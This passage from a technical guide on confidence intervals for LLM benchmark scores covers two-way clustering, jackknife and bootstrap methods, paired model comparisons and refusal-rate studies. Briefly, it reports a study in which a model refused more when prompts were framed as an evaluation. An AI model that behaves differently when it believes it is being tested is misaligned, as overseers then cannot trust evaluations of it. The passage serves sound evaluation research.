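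The pigeonhole bootstrap counts the variance left after row and column effects about three times. On large grids, this makes the standard error about 73% too large if all items are independent, but the excess is negligible if row or column effects dominate. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch proved in 2018 that the method is consistent when such effects are present, and a bootstrap by Konrad Menzel adapts to cases where they may be absent. With only four framings, the pigeonhole bootstrap still draws from the same four, so the evaluator should combine its standard error with a t multiplier instead of using the middle 95% of the resampled averages as the interval.

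### Two-way simulations of the jackknife

The two-way jackknife applies the delete-one procedure three times, first leaving out one row at a time, then one column, then one intersection. It then adds the row and column variances and subtracts the intersection variance, as usual. On a full grid, this equals the usual estimate with a separate small-sample factor for each term, so it gives 0.192 again for the 4 by 5 table. The two estimates can differ only when clusters have unequal sizes or some row-column combinations are missing.

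Unequal group sizes make the conventional two-way variance estimate especially inaccurate. The row and column terms are too small because they are based on few clusters. The intersection term is nearly right because it has many more clusters, so subtracting it from the sum of the other two makes the estimate too small by an even larger proportion.

In their 2024 paper, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb simulated regressions with 10,000 observations, grouped into 15 clusters in one dimension and 12 in the other. Each regression had ten explanatory variables and a fixed effect for every cluster. The tested variable had no true effect, so a sound 5% test should reject in 5% of samples. With equal cluster sizes, the conventional test rejected noticeably too often, while the jackknife test was very close to 5%. As sizes became more unequal in both dimensions, the conventional test's false positive rate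 increased sharply, while the jackknife's hardly changed. The conventional test's rate increased more slowly when sizes varied in only one dimension.

These experiments test the slope of an explanatory variable, not a benchmark mean. The fixed effects and extra variables absorb some of the similarity within clusters, so the residuals reflect the true errors less accurately. In a few further experiments, the team replaced the fixed effects with a single constant. The jackknife still did very well, and the conventional test still got worse, though more slowly, as the team added explanatory variables. A benchmark mean has no explanatory variables, so the conventional interval should perform better than in the main experiments.

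The team also tested the methods on real data about the hourly earnings of 28,599 young immigrant men in Canada. The data cover 12 years and 10 provinces, with 163 to 6,554 observations per province. In each of 100,000 trials, the team added an invented variable that resembled the minimum wage but had no effect on earnings, then tested it at the 5% level.

| Clustering | False positives, conventional | False positives, jackknife |
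|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Year | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Province | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| Year and province | 24.3% | 6.5% |
| Largest of the year, province and two-way standard errors | 23.2% | 5.7% |
| Year and province, two-term estimator | 14.5% | 2.5% |

The team recommends using the largest jackknife standard error, with min(G, H) − 1 degrees of freedom. For a benchmark score, the comparison should also include the standard error clustered by intersection, because of cases like the checkerboard.

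### Checking several methods on the same data

MacKinnon mainly advises computing several intervals and investigating if they disagree. If the usual and jackknife standard errors are very similar, both are probably reliable. An effective number of clusters far below the actual number, C, is a warning sign. For a plain benchmark score, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the clusters' squared shares of the items, and it equals C when all clusters have the same size. With 50 clusters, MacKinnon would expect difficulties if the effective number were 11.2, but reasonably reliable results from many methods if it were 48.7. SWE-bench Verified has 12 clusters and an effective number of 3.9. The jackknife's intermediate results also show whether leaving out one cluster changes the score a great deal.

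When the methods disagree, MacKinnon recommends a simulation that copies the structure of the actual data. An evaluator could do this for a benchmark as follows:

1. Keep the real families and their sizes, and set the true accuracy to the observed score.
2. Choose a plausible rho and draw a success rate for each family from a beta distribution with that rho.
3. Draw the item scores, compute an interval with each method and record whether it contains the true accuracy.
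4. Repeat this thousands of times, then try other values of rho.

Trying several values matters, as one of MacKinnon's examples shows. In an experiment with 627 women in 12 economics classes, some of the women met successful women who had majored in economics. With a rho of 0.25, a 5% test using the jackknife rejected a true hypothesis in only 2.5% of simulated samples, so its intervals were too wide. The usual method rejected in 10.9%. In a second check, which kept the real outcomes and reassigned the treatment at random, the jackknife rejected in 9.4% of trials and the usual method in 18.7%. Hansen's version, which also adjusts the degrees of freedom, rejected in 4.6%, and a restricted wild bootstrap in 6.3%. This check needs a treatment to reassign, so it suits experiments on prompts but not a plain score.

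### A Bayesian interval for small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for leaving normal approximations behind when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. For clustered questions, they simulated data in three steps:

1. Draw the model's overall accuracy, θ, evenly between 0 and 1, and a number d from a gamma distribution with shape and scale 1.
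2. Draw each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Its mean is θ, and a smaller d makes clusters more different.
3. Draw each answer as right or wrong with its cluster's success rate.

They drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 datasets for each value and benchmark size, with sizes from 3 to 100 questions. In small samples, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered one had the correct coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that models the clusters had correct coverage at every size. The comparison is not evidence against the corrections described above, because the clustered interval used neither the jackknife nor a t multiplier.

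The Bayesian method draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from its priors, which are the distributions used in step 1. It weights each pair by the probability, given that pair, of the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and reports the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and the interval has a sensible width even if the model gets everything right.

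A test favours the Bayesian method if it generates data from the same distributions the method assumes, because a correctly computed 95% Bayesian interval then has 95% coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with θ either drawn from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the method kept its uniform prior. Coverage stayed close to the target.

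These checks changed the distribution of θ but not that of d, which determines how similar items in a cluster are. In this model, rho equals 1 / (d + 1), so the prior gives a 95% probability that rho is above 0.25 and about a 1 in 8,000 probability that it is below 0.1. This suits variants of one mathematics problem, with a rho of about 0.74, but not repositories with a rho of 0.03. Practically none of 10,000 draws would have a rho that low, so the method could not estimate rho correctly however many tasks the benchmark had, and its intervals would tend to be too wide. An evaluator who expects weak similarity should choose a prior for d that allows much larger values, then check coverage by simulation.

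## Checking the assumptions of multiway clustering

The two-way formula requires that items sharing no labelled cluster are uncorrelated, that the clusters are interchangeable draws from the population of interest, and that the benchmark score is close to normally distributed. A jackknife or a larger multiplier can correct for having few clusters, but not for violations of these assumptions.

### Links between items that share no label

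Items in different rows and columns of the grid can be related in ways that the labels don't show. For example, templates from the main and harder versions of GSM-Symbolic can have different names but pose nearly the same problem because they share a seed question. People who write items on different topics may copy from the same website. A model may also perform similarly on related categories, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

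Even a small correlation within pairs that share no label matters, because there are so many of these pairs. In the earlier example with 440 requests and 20 rewritings, about 95% of all pairs share neither a request nor a rewriting. A correlation of only 0.01 within these pairs would raise the variance of the score from 0.0012 to about 0.0035. The true standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and an interval based on 3.5 points would have about 75% coverage.

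Some methods allow for similarity that fades with distance. Jochmans (2026), in *Two-Way Clustering with Non-Exchangeable Data*, lets any two observations be dependent as long as the dependence vanishes when their positions in the grid are far apart. The wild bootstrap in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* allows correlation between nearby rows and between columns that are close in time. Both methods need a meaningful distance, such as how many months apart two items were written. Topics rarely have one, so merging similar topics into one cluster is usually simpler, provided enough clusters remain.

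### Causes common to every item

No calculation on a single model's scores can reveal a correlation that is the same for all pairs of items. Suppose that every score contains a deviation common to the whole benchmark:

score = overall mean + common deviation + row deviation + column deviation + remainder.

The common deviation shifts the benchmark score by as much as it shifts each item's score, so subtracting the benchmark score from the item scores removes it. The residuals, and every variance estimate that uses them, are therefore the same whether the common deviation is zero or 20 points.

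The residual products confirm this. The residuals add up to zero, so their products over all ordered pairs, including each item with itself, also add up to zero. In the earlier table of 4 framings and 5 topics, the pairs that share a framing or a topic contribute 10.4, so the pairs that share neither must contribute −10.4, however strong their true correlation is.

A benchmark written entirely by one language model can have such a common cause. The model may write many items in a similar style, leave out certain kinds of difficulty or repeat the same mistake in many answer keys. The writer is then a clustering dimension with only one cluster, so the data can't be used to estimate how the score would change with another writer. This matters if the benchmark is supposed to measure a general skill, but not if the target is performance on items by that model.

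Training data can also affect every item at once. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They trained Olmo 3, a small open model, on duplicates of half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The standard error fell from 3.0 points to about 2.2, so the interval narrowed while the score moved by about seven of the original standard errors.

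The new interval is correct if the target is the model's ability on MuSR-style problems, which did improve, but not if the target is reasoning in general. The model's score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed between 28% and 30%. That is only weak evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR, because the score was close to the 24% expected from guessing and the test may have been too hard for the model.

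A lower rate of duplicates had a smaller but still large effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. When they added MuSR duplicates at this rate for half of the problems, each of three models was 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because accuracy fell during training without duplicates. Semantic duplicates barely helped on a set of logic puzzles, but duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%.

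Developers can't rely on standard filters to remove such duplicates, because no single method the team tested caught more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs they had found.

Contamination can instead affect only part of a benchmark. Including exact copies of half of the MBPP problems in the training data raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by 2.4 points on the rest. If a website in the training data contains the solutions to one group of items, those items form an unlabeled cluster.

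### Clusters as interchangeable draws

Most proofs for two-way clustering assume that the grid is exchangeable, which means that relabelling the rows or the columns would not change the joint distribution of the scores. For a grid of framings and topics, it must make no difference which framing has the number 1 and which has the number 7. Under this assumption, and if items that share no cluster are independent, a theorem by David Aldous and Douglas Hoover shows that every score has the form

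Y = f(row, column, cell).

The row term stands for everything about a framing that affects the model, and the column term does the same for a topic. The cell term covers whatever is specific to one combination, including the randomness of the model's answer. The terms are independent random draws, and f is the same function for the whole grid. f can have any shape, so the model may respond to a framing very differently depending on the topic.

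Hand-picked framings are not independent draws, and the effect on the interval depends on how the builders picked them. If they chose one framing of each major kind, the average will vary less between versions of the benchmark than it would with random framings, so the interval is probably too wide.

Choosing framings because they work is much worse. Suppose a safety team tries 100 framings whose compliance rates are normally distributed with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and keeps the ten most effective. These ten would average about 37%, with a standard deviation of only about 4 points. With many requests, the 95% interval would be roughly 34% to 40%, although framings of this kind average 20%. Selection raises the centre of the interval and narrows it. The result can describe these ten attacks or indicate what a determined attacker could achieve, but it is not a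 valid estimate for framings in general.

Exchangeability also implies that all rows have the same distribution, but Yap's proof doesn't require this. It allows some framings to have more variable results than others, as long as items that share no cluster are independent and no single cluster dominates the variance. Even under these weaker conditions, the average estimates the compliance rate only for the framings that were selected.

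Bootstraps are more fragile. In an example by Yap, the odd-numbered clusters lie 1 point below the overall mean and the even-numbered ones lie 2 points above it, but the odd-numbered clusters contain twice as many items, so the deviations cancel over all items. A bootstrap that resamples the cluster averages with equal probability would still centre its results half a point too high.

### When the average is not normal

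With one-way clustering, the average of many independent clusters is approximately normal as long as no cluster dominates. This may not hold for two-way clustering, even on a very large grid, if the rows and columns have no average effects of their own (the degenerate case).

The earlier checkerboard, in which academic framings worked only on technical topics and role-plays only on personal ones, is an example. If both kinds of framing and both kinds of topic are equally common in the population, no framing or topic has a higher compliance rate than another on average. The simplest formula for this pattern is

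Y = (row effect) × (column effect),

where both effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y is the deviation from the true average. On a full grid with N rows and T columns, the average of all the products equals the average row effect times the average column effect. Multiplying it by √(NT) gives

√(NT) × average = (√N × average row effect) × (√T × average column effect).

In large samples, the factors on the right are independent standard normal variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and the scaled average is their product. The error is zero if the benchmark's mix of framings is balanced, whatever its topics, and large if the mixes of framings and topics are both unbalanced. The distribution therefore has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

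The unusual shape alone does little harm to a 95% interval. The product of two standard normal variables lies outside plus or minus 1.96 about 6.5% of the time, so an evaluator who knew the true standard error would get coverage of 93.5%. The main problem is that the two-way formula can't estimate this standard error:

| Quantity, multiplied by NT | Value on a large grid |
|---|---|
| True variance of the average | 1 |
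| V(row) | Z₂² |
| V(column) | Z₁² |
| V(intersection) | 1 |
| Two-way estimate | Z₁² + Z₂² − 1 |

The two-way estimate is correct on average, since Z₁² and Z₂² both have a mean of 1, but it does not converge as the grid grows. It is negative whenever Z₁² + Z₂² is below 1, which happens 39% of the time. Software that replaces a negative variance with zero then reports a zero-width interval. In simulations by Hounyo and colleagues, the usual interval had about 60% coverage for such data, and these zero-width intervals can explain nearly all of its failures.

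### How common the problem is

Menzel (2016) proved in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the average in all cases. For example, adding a constant of 1/√T to every column effect (a tenth of a standard deviation with 100 topics) gives the rows a weak average effect. This effect accounts for half of the variance of the average and changes the shape of its distribution. But 1/√T is also the standard error of the average column effect, so the data can't reliably show whether the constant is there.

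Menzel therefore proposed a bootstrap that is correct for any fixed process when the grid is large enough:

1. Split each score into the overall mean, a row deviation, a column deviation and a remainder.
2. Draw rows and columns at random with replacement and take their deviations.
3. Take the remainder where each drawn row meets each drawn column. Multiply it by two random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for the row and one for the column.
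4. Shrink the row and column deviations to remove the noise they contain. Set them to zero if their estimated variances are below a threshold, such as log(N) / N.
5. Average the resulting scores, and repeat the procedure many times.

The random numbers in step 3 reproduce the product structure, so the bootstrap can approximate a non-normal distribution. The threshold in step 4 can cause the procedure to discard a small but important row effect. A conservative version avoids this by assuming larger row and column effects whenever the estimates fall below the threshold.

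*On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* (Chiang and Sasaki, 2023) replied that the problem is rare in practice. The paper describes the interaction between rows and columns as a sum of J products, each with its own row effect and column effect. The sum is close to normal when it has many products of similar size, even if each product is not normal. This requires the sum of all λ⁴ divided by the square of the sum of all λ² to be close to zero, where λ is the weight of a product. With equal weights, this ratio is 1/J. In simulations on a 50 by 50 grid, the usual intervals had fairly accurate coverage with 50 or 100 products, even with no other row effects, column effects or cell noise. With a single product and no other row or column effects, their coverage was much too low.

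A language model's response to a framed request plausibly depends on many interacting factors, such as the request's length, tone, vocabulary and apparent purpose. Most benchmarks also have clear row or column effects, because models refuse some requests more often than others. The degenerate case is most likely when a benchmark's builders balance opposites, for example by pairing each claim with its negation or each political framing with its opposite.

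### Random answers as cell noise

Cell noise is not enough to make the usual standard error valid when there are few products and no row or column effects, although Chiang and Sasaki list it as valid in a summary table. This case matters for benchmarks because language models' answers are partly random, which would seem to supply such noise. Menzel adds noise to the product example and shows that the scaled average becomes a weighted sum of Z₁Z₂ and a separate normal variable. Both parts shrink at the same rate as the grid grows, so the noise reduces the product's relative weight but never eliminates it. When Chiang and Sasaki added noise to a single product in their own simulations, the usual intervals still had low coverage, which supports Menzel's result.

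The amount of noise is therefore what matters. Suppose that a model complies with probability 0.8 when the framing suits the topic and 0.2 when it doesn't, and that half of all combinations are of each kind. The interaction has a variance of 0.09, and the randomness of a single answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Noise thus makes up 64% of the total. If the evaluator averages ten answers per prompt, its variance falls to 0.016, or 15% of the total. Extending the calculation for the pure product gives these results for large grids:

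| Cell noise as a share of the variance | Negative variance estimates | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 60% |
| 15% (ten answers per prompt) | 34% | 64% |
| 50% | 0% | 88% |
| 64% (one answer per prompt) | 0% | 94% |

In this example, the usual interval has nearly correct coverage when the model gives one random answer per prompt. Averaging ten answers per prompt makes the score more precise, but it removes the noise that kept the coverage nearly correct. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect, and so does testing a model that is almost certain to comply or almost certain to refuse. An evaluator therefore can't assume that random answers will give the usual interval correct coverage.

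Rare events are a partial exception. Chiang and Sasaki cite results for 0/1 scores whose success rate, p, is close to zero. The standard deviation of the interaction is then proportional to p and that of the noise to √p, so the noise dominates. This applies to a safety test in which every prompt has a small chance of producing a harmful answer, but not to one in which a few combinations of topic and framing nearly always produce one. If there are only a handful of harmful answers, the small count also makes the normal approximation poor.

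### Random matching

Hounyo and colleagues avoid Menzel's impossibility result by replacing the full average with a different estimate of the same target. Their method needs a complete grid:

1. Treat the dimension with fewer clusters as the rows, and assign a different column to each row at random.
2. Average the N scores at these intersections. No two of them share a row or a column, so they are independent and ordinary statistics apply.
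3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are B averages, then take the mean of these averages. The recommended B is the cube root of N, rounded down.
4. Estimate the variance of the result from the whole grid as

   (1 − 1/B) × (row variance / N + column variance / T + remaining variance / (NT)) + total variance / (NB).

5. Extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to each side.

The variances in step 4 are those of the row averages, the column averages, the remainders and the individual scores, none of which can be negative. The method works because choosing intersections at random adds an approximately normal error that is much larger than the non-normal error of the full average. With too many matchings, the added error is no longer much larger, and the total error becomes non-normal again, so B has to grow more slowly than N.

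The following table gives simulated coverage on a 100 by 100 grid, with the average interval length in brackets. In the last row, the column effects contain the small constant from Menzel's argument.

| Data | Usual two-way | Menzel's bootstrap | Random matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 94.2% (0.039) | 94.6% (0.039) | 95.7% (0.205) |
| Row and column effects only | 95.0% (0.551) | 95.0% (0.553) | 95.0% (0.551) |
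| Pure product | 59.7% (0.030) | 95.9% (0.045) | 95.9% (0.203) |
| Product with a small constant | 72.8% (0.044) | 92.2% (0.050) | 95.7% (0.207) |

Random matching had accurate coverage throughout, but its intervals were four to five times as long as those of Menzel's bootstrap, except when row and column effects explained all the variation. Menzel's bootstrap lost some coverage in the last row of the table because it usually discarded the row effect, whose variance of 0.01 is below the method's threshold of 0.046.

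The method would make estimates considerably less precise on a typical benchmark. In the example with 440 requests and 20 rewritings, it would use two matchings, so at most 40 of the 8,800 scores, and the standard error would be 8.1 points instead of 3.5. Random matching also relies on exchangeability, so it can't correct for hand-picked framings or for a cause common to all items.

Another safeguard is to use the largest of the two-way standard error and the three one-way standard errors, as in the discussion of negative variances. In both product designs, the columns have no average effect. If the evaluator holds the columns fixed, the row averages are independent draws around the true mean, so clustering by row gives accurate coverage on a large grid, with or without cell noise. An interval based on the largest standard error is at least as wide, so its coverage is at least 95%. For the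 pure product, it misses the true mean only if Z₁ and Z₂ are both more than 1.96 from zero, which happens at most once in 400 samples. Its average length on a 100 by 100 grid would be about 0.05, a quarter of the length from random matching.

This argument doesn't apply if rows and columns both have weak average effects. In that case, the 2025 tests by Davezies and colleagues have a stronger theoretical basis.

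### Diagnostics

To look for hidden links, an evaluator can list pairs of items that share no label but are very similar, for instance in their text embeddings, author or date. The average product of the two residuals in each pair, divided by the variance of a single score, estimates the correlation within these pairs. If there are no hidden links, it should be close to the value for the other pairs that share no label, which is usually slightly below zero. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and that the share was much lower among less similar pairs, so a person or another model has to check the candidates.

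As before, correlation within suspected groups is a reason to cluster on them only if the groups are sampled rather than fixed. Qiu clustered the problems in MATH-500 by their 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated benchmark contained only 12 of the combinations, widening the interval to account for clustering raised coverage from 58% to 95%. When every benchmark had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval already had 99% coverage.

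Evaluators need data from outside the benchmark to find a cause common to all its items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves on the first benchmark but not on the second, contamination is one possible explanation. An evaluator can also ask another team, or another model, to write a small independent version of the benchmark. A large gap between scores on the two versions shows that the interval for either one is too narrow to serve as an interval for the general skill, but a small gap is less informative because both versions may share training data or blind spots.

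Exchangeability has to be checked mainly from records of how the benchmark was built, because the scores of the framings that were kept can't show how the rejected ones would have performed. The evaluator should find out how many framings the builders tried, how many they kept and whether they looked at results before choosing. Plotting cluster averages in order of creation can also reveal a trend, for example if later framings are refinements of earlier successes.

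To check for the degenerate case, the evaluator can estimate the row, column and remaining variances and calculate how much each contributes to the variance of the average. Rows and columns together account for 99% of that variance in the example with 440 requests and 20 rewritings, and 86% in the table of 4 framings and 5 topics. If their share is close to 100% and there are many clusters of similar importance, the average is approximately normal regardless of the form of the interactions.

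If the share is low, a singular value decomposition can split the table of remainders into a sum of products, each with one row effect and one column effect. Each squared singular value measures the variation its product explains. Chiang and Sasaki's ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for the earlier checkerboard, which is a single product. Random answers lower the ratio by spreading variation over many small products. An evaluator with several answers per prompt can therefore divide the answers into halves and check whether the same pattern appears in both.

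These checks can identify a strong row effect or a single dominant product, but not the small constant in Menzel's example. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* presents an automatic classifier for the types of large-sample behaviour and proves that the classifier has the same limit. No procedure can always distinguish the one type for which reliable estimation is impossible from a similar type for which it is possible. When the row and column share is low or uncertain, the evaluator should therefore use a conservative interval even if the diagnostics show no problem.

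## Comparing two models and pooling results from many

Evaluators often care more about whether one model outscores another than about either model's score. If both models answered the same items, the difference between their scores needs its own standard error, which is usually much smaller than the one obtained by combining the two models' separate standard errors.

### The paired difference

For each item, the evaluator subtracts the second model's score from the first's, which gives 1, 0 or −1 when items are scored 0 or 1. The average of these paired differences equals the difference between the two benchmark scores. To get its standard error, the evaluator applies the one-way procedure to the paired differences instead of the item scores, so existing software works unchanged. This is the formula Miller gives for clustered comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models,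 also starts from a table of items instead of two overall scores.

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same items hard. Each model's score on an item consists of its own average, the difficulty that both models experience, and a deviation of its own. Subtraction removes the shared difficulty. If the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller puts the reduction at one third in a worked example, but the paper's own formula gives one half.)

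What remains is the way the two models respond differently to the same families. Suppose that two models each score about 60% on 100 items in ten families, and that the variance of a single score divides as follows:

| Part of the variance | Shared by both models | Specific to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Between families | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Within families | 0.04 | 0.08 |

For each model alone, rho is 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. The difference between the two models contains only the parts specific to each. The variances of those parts add up to 0.04 between families and 0.16 within them, so rho for the difference is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2.

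| Calculation | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, clustered by family | 16.2 points |
| Paired, clustered by family | 7.5 points |
| Paired, items treated as independent | 4.5 points |

Clustering matters less here than it did for a single score, but ignoring it would still make the standard error 40% too small. The effect can be even smaller. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects, the standard error of the top model's lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard barely changed. The effect can also be large, for instance if one model had extra training on a few of the repositories in a coding benchmark.

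Randomness in the answers doesn't cancel, because the two models' random errors are independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this randomness typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when two models are compared, so averaging several answers per item can reveal much smaller differences. Averaging also makes it more important to account for families. In the example above, suppose that 0.07 of the 0.08 comes from random answers. With ten answers per item, the clustered standard error falls only from 7.5 to 6.6 points, while the standard error that ignores families falls from 4.5 to 2.7.

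Comparing a model with itself is a useful check on an evaluation, but it can't show whether the evaluator clustered the items correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, using two samples of answers from one model, and separately resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Two samples from the same model share all their family effects, which cancel completely in the comparison, so the test would succeed even if the evaluator had ignored the families.

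### A second model in the 4 by 5 table

In the earlier table of four framings and five topics, the model complied with 8 of 20 prompts. Suppose that a second model complies with 5, all of which the first model also complied with:

| Framing | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Topic D | Topic E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

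The models differ on only three prompts, so the mean difference is 3/20 = 0.15. Those three prompts each have a residual of 0.85, and the other 17 each have a residual of −0.15.

| Framing | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Topic D | Topic E | Sum of residuals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
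| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5625 |
| **Sum of residuals** | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | | |
| **Square** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.36 | | |

The squares add up to 0.75 for framings and 3.2 for topics, and the 20 squared residuals add up to 2.55. Dividing by 400 gives the variances:

| Clustering | Variance | Standard error | Standard error with factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent items) | 0.006375 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
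| Framing | 0.001875 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| Topic | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Framing and topic | 0.0035 | 0.059 | 0.076 |

For the first model alone, framings were the main source of similarity. Most of that similarity cancels in the difference between the models, because both comply more often in framings 1 and 2. Without pairing, the two-way standard error of the difference would be 0.209.

The two-way standard error of 0.059 is suspiciously smaller than the independent-items value of 0.080. Taken at face value, it means differences within the same framing or topic tend to offset one another. The only evidence for this is that the three prompts happen to be in three different framings. If three prompts were placed in the table at random, they would all be in different framings 44% of the time. The two-way estimate would be below the independent-items value in 74% of such tables, and negative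 in 21%.

With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the difference is statistically significant if the standard error is 0.059, but not if it is 0.089, the largest of the four values. With small-sample factors and 3 degrees of freedom, the interval based on the largest value is 0.15 plus or minus 0.32.

Two-way estimates are more likely to be small for a difference between two models' scores than for a single score, because subtraction removes much of the row and column effects. If the models differ mainly in which combinations of framing and topic they comply with, the difference in scores can approach the degenerate case even when neither model's own score does.

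Sometimes a smaller clustered standard error has a real cause. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse 141 requests about protein research. The requests form 47 bundles, each applying one type of task to a benign target, a borderline target and a "dual-use" target, which has clear potential for misuse. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly refused 23 requests that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had mostly answered. No request changed in the other direction, so the difference is 16.3 points.

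Those 23 requests come from 23 different bundles. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request and more than 90% of the borderline ones, so in most bundles only the benign request could change. Clustering by bundle gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for independent requests. The smaller value is credible because there are 47 clusters and a clear reason for the offsetting within bundles. Weidener and colleagues instead tested 703 individual answers, of which 112 changed to a refusal and one changed the other way. That test greatly overstates the amount of evidence, since each request had up to five nearly identical answers, but the conclusion is the same.

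### Few items and many comparisons

Researchers can also compare how two models react to a change in the prompt. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented the same 20 safety items as part of an evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a plain request. They wrote two paraphrases of each version and collected seven answers to each paraphrase, for a total of 840 answers per model. Compared with the plain request, the evaluation framing raised refusals by 11.8 points in OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model, but made no difference to the base model it was trained from.

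Burnat and Davidson clustered by item because both models answered the same items, and obtained a p-value of 0.050 for the difference between the two reactions. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would give about 0.065, close to the 0.062 they obtained by resampling whole items. For harmful answers, resampling raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.18. One of the 20 items supplied 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful answers, so the small p-value depended on an approximation that is unreliable when one cluster dominates. Burnat and Davidson describe the study as a pilot and plan a version with 480 items.

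Comparing many models also increases the chance of a false positive. Six models, for example, form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* addresses this situation with a joint analysis of all models on 1,497 questions. A simple alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.94 with many clusters, and from 2.26 to about 4 with ten.

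### When models are a clustering dimension

Many studies pool results from several models to draw a conclusion about language models in general. The earlier distinction between fixed and sampled dimensions then applies to the models as well as the items. If the claim concerns only the tested models, they are fixed, and the evaluator can cluster on items alone. If it concerns language models in general or all of one developer's models, the tested models are a sample, and the evaluator should cluster on both models and items.

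The number of models then limits the precision, however many items each one answers. Many models also share a developer or predecessor, so they are not random draws, which is why clustering by vendor weakened the JudgeSense results.

**A developer's effect on refusals.** *RefusalBench* also tests whether Anthropic's models refuse more than others. The regression covers 12,684 answers from 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, and adjusts for task type and risk level. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues report a 95% interval for this ratio of 14.58 to 30.34 when they cluster on requests and 5.70 to 77.55 when they cluster on models. On the regression's logarithmic scale, clustering on models instead of requests makes the standard error 3.6 times as large.

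Clustering on requests can't capture the main source of uncertainty, which is variation between models, because every request went to the same 18 models. In an analysis with separate effects for models and requests, the variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between requests. Weidener and colleagues rightly prefer the wider interval and give both in their abstract. Clustering on both models and requests would widen that interval only slightly, to at most 5.4 to 82.

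Even the wider interval probably understates the uncertainty about Anthropic's models in general, because the four tested models are closely related. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched answers, and 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals had the same recorded reason, so all four may share a filter. Replacing the normal multiplier with 3.18, the value for four clusters, would give an interval of roughly 2.5 to 175. The refusal rate would still be clearly higher, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

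Clustering by developer would not solve the problem, because Anthropic would be a single cluster. The regression fits Anthropic's average exactly, so its residuals would sum to about zero and contribute almost nothing to the variance. A simpler approach is to compare the average refusal rates of the 12 developers in the regression. Anthropic ranks second at 79%, behind Moonshot AI, whose only tested model refused 95%. The data therefore support a claim about Anthropic's models as users could access them in May 2026, but are weak evidence that Anthropic is exceptional among developers.

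**The effect of earlier verdicts.** *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier yes/no verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models judged 63 pieces of code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other verdicts. Temkit calculated a bias score for each combination of model, item, history type and history length. The 8,387 scores averaged −0.054.

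The interval for this average depends on what counts as an independent observation:

| Independent units | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8,387 scores | −0.062 to −0.046 |
| 63 items | about −0.067 to −0.041 |
| 12 models | −0.088 to −0.023 |
| 6 developers | −0.117 to −0.020 |

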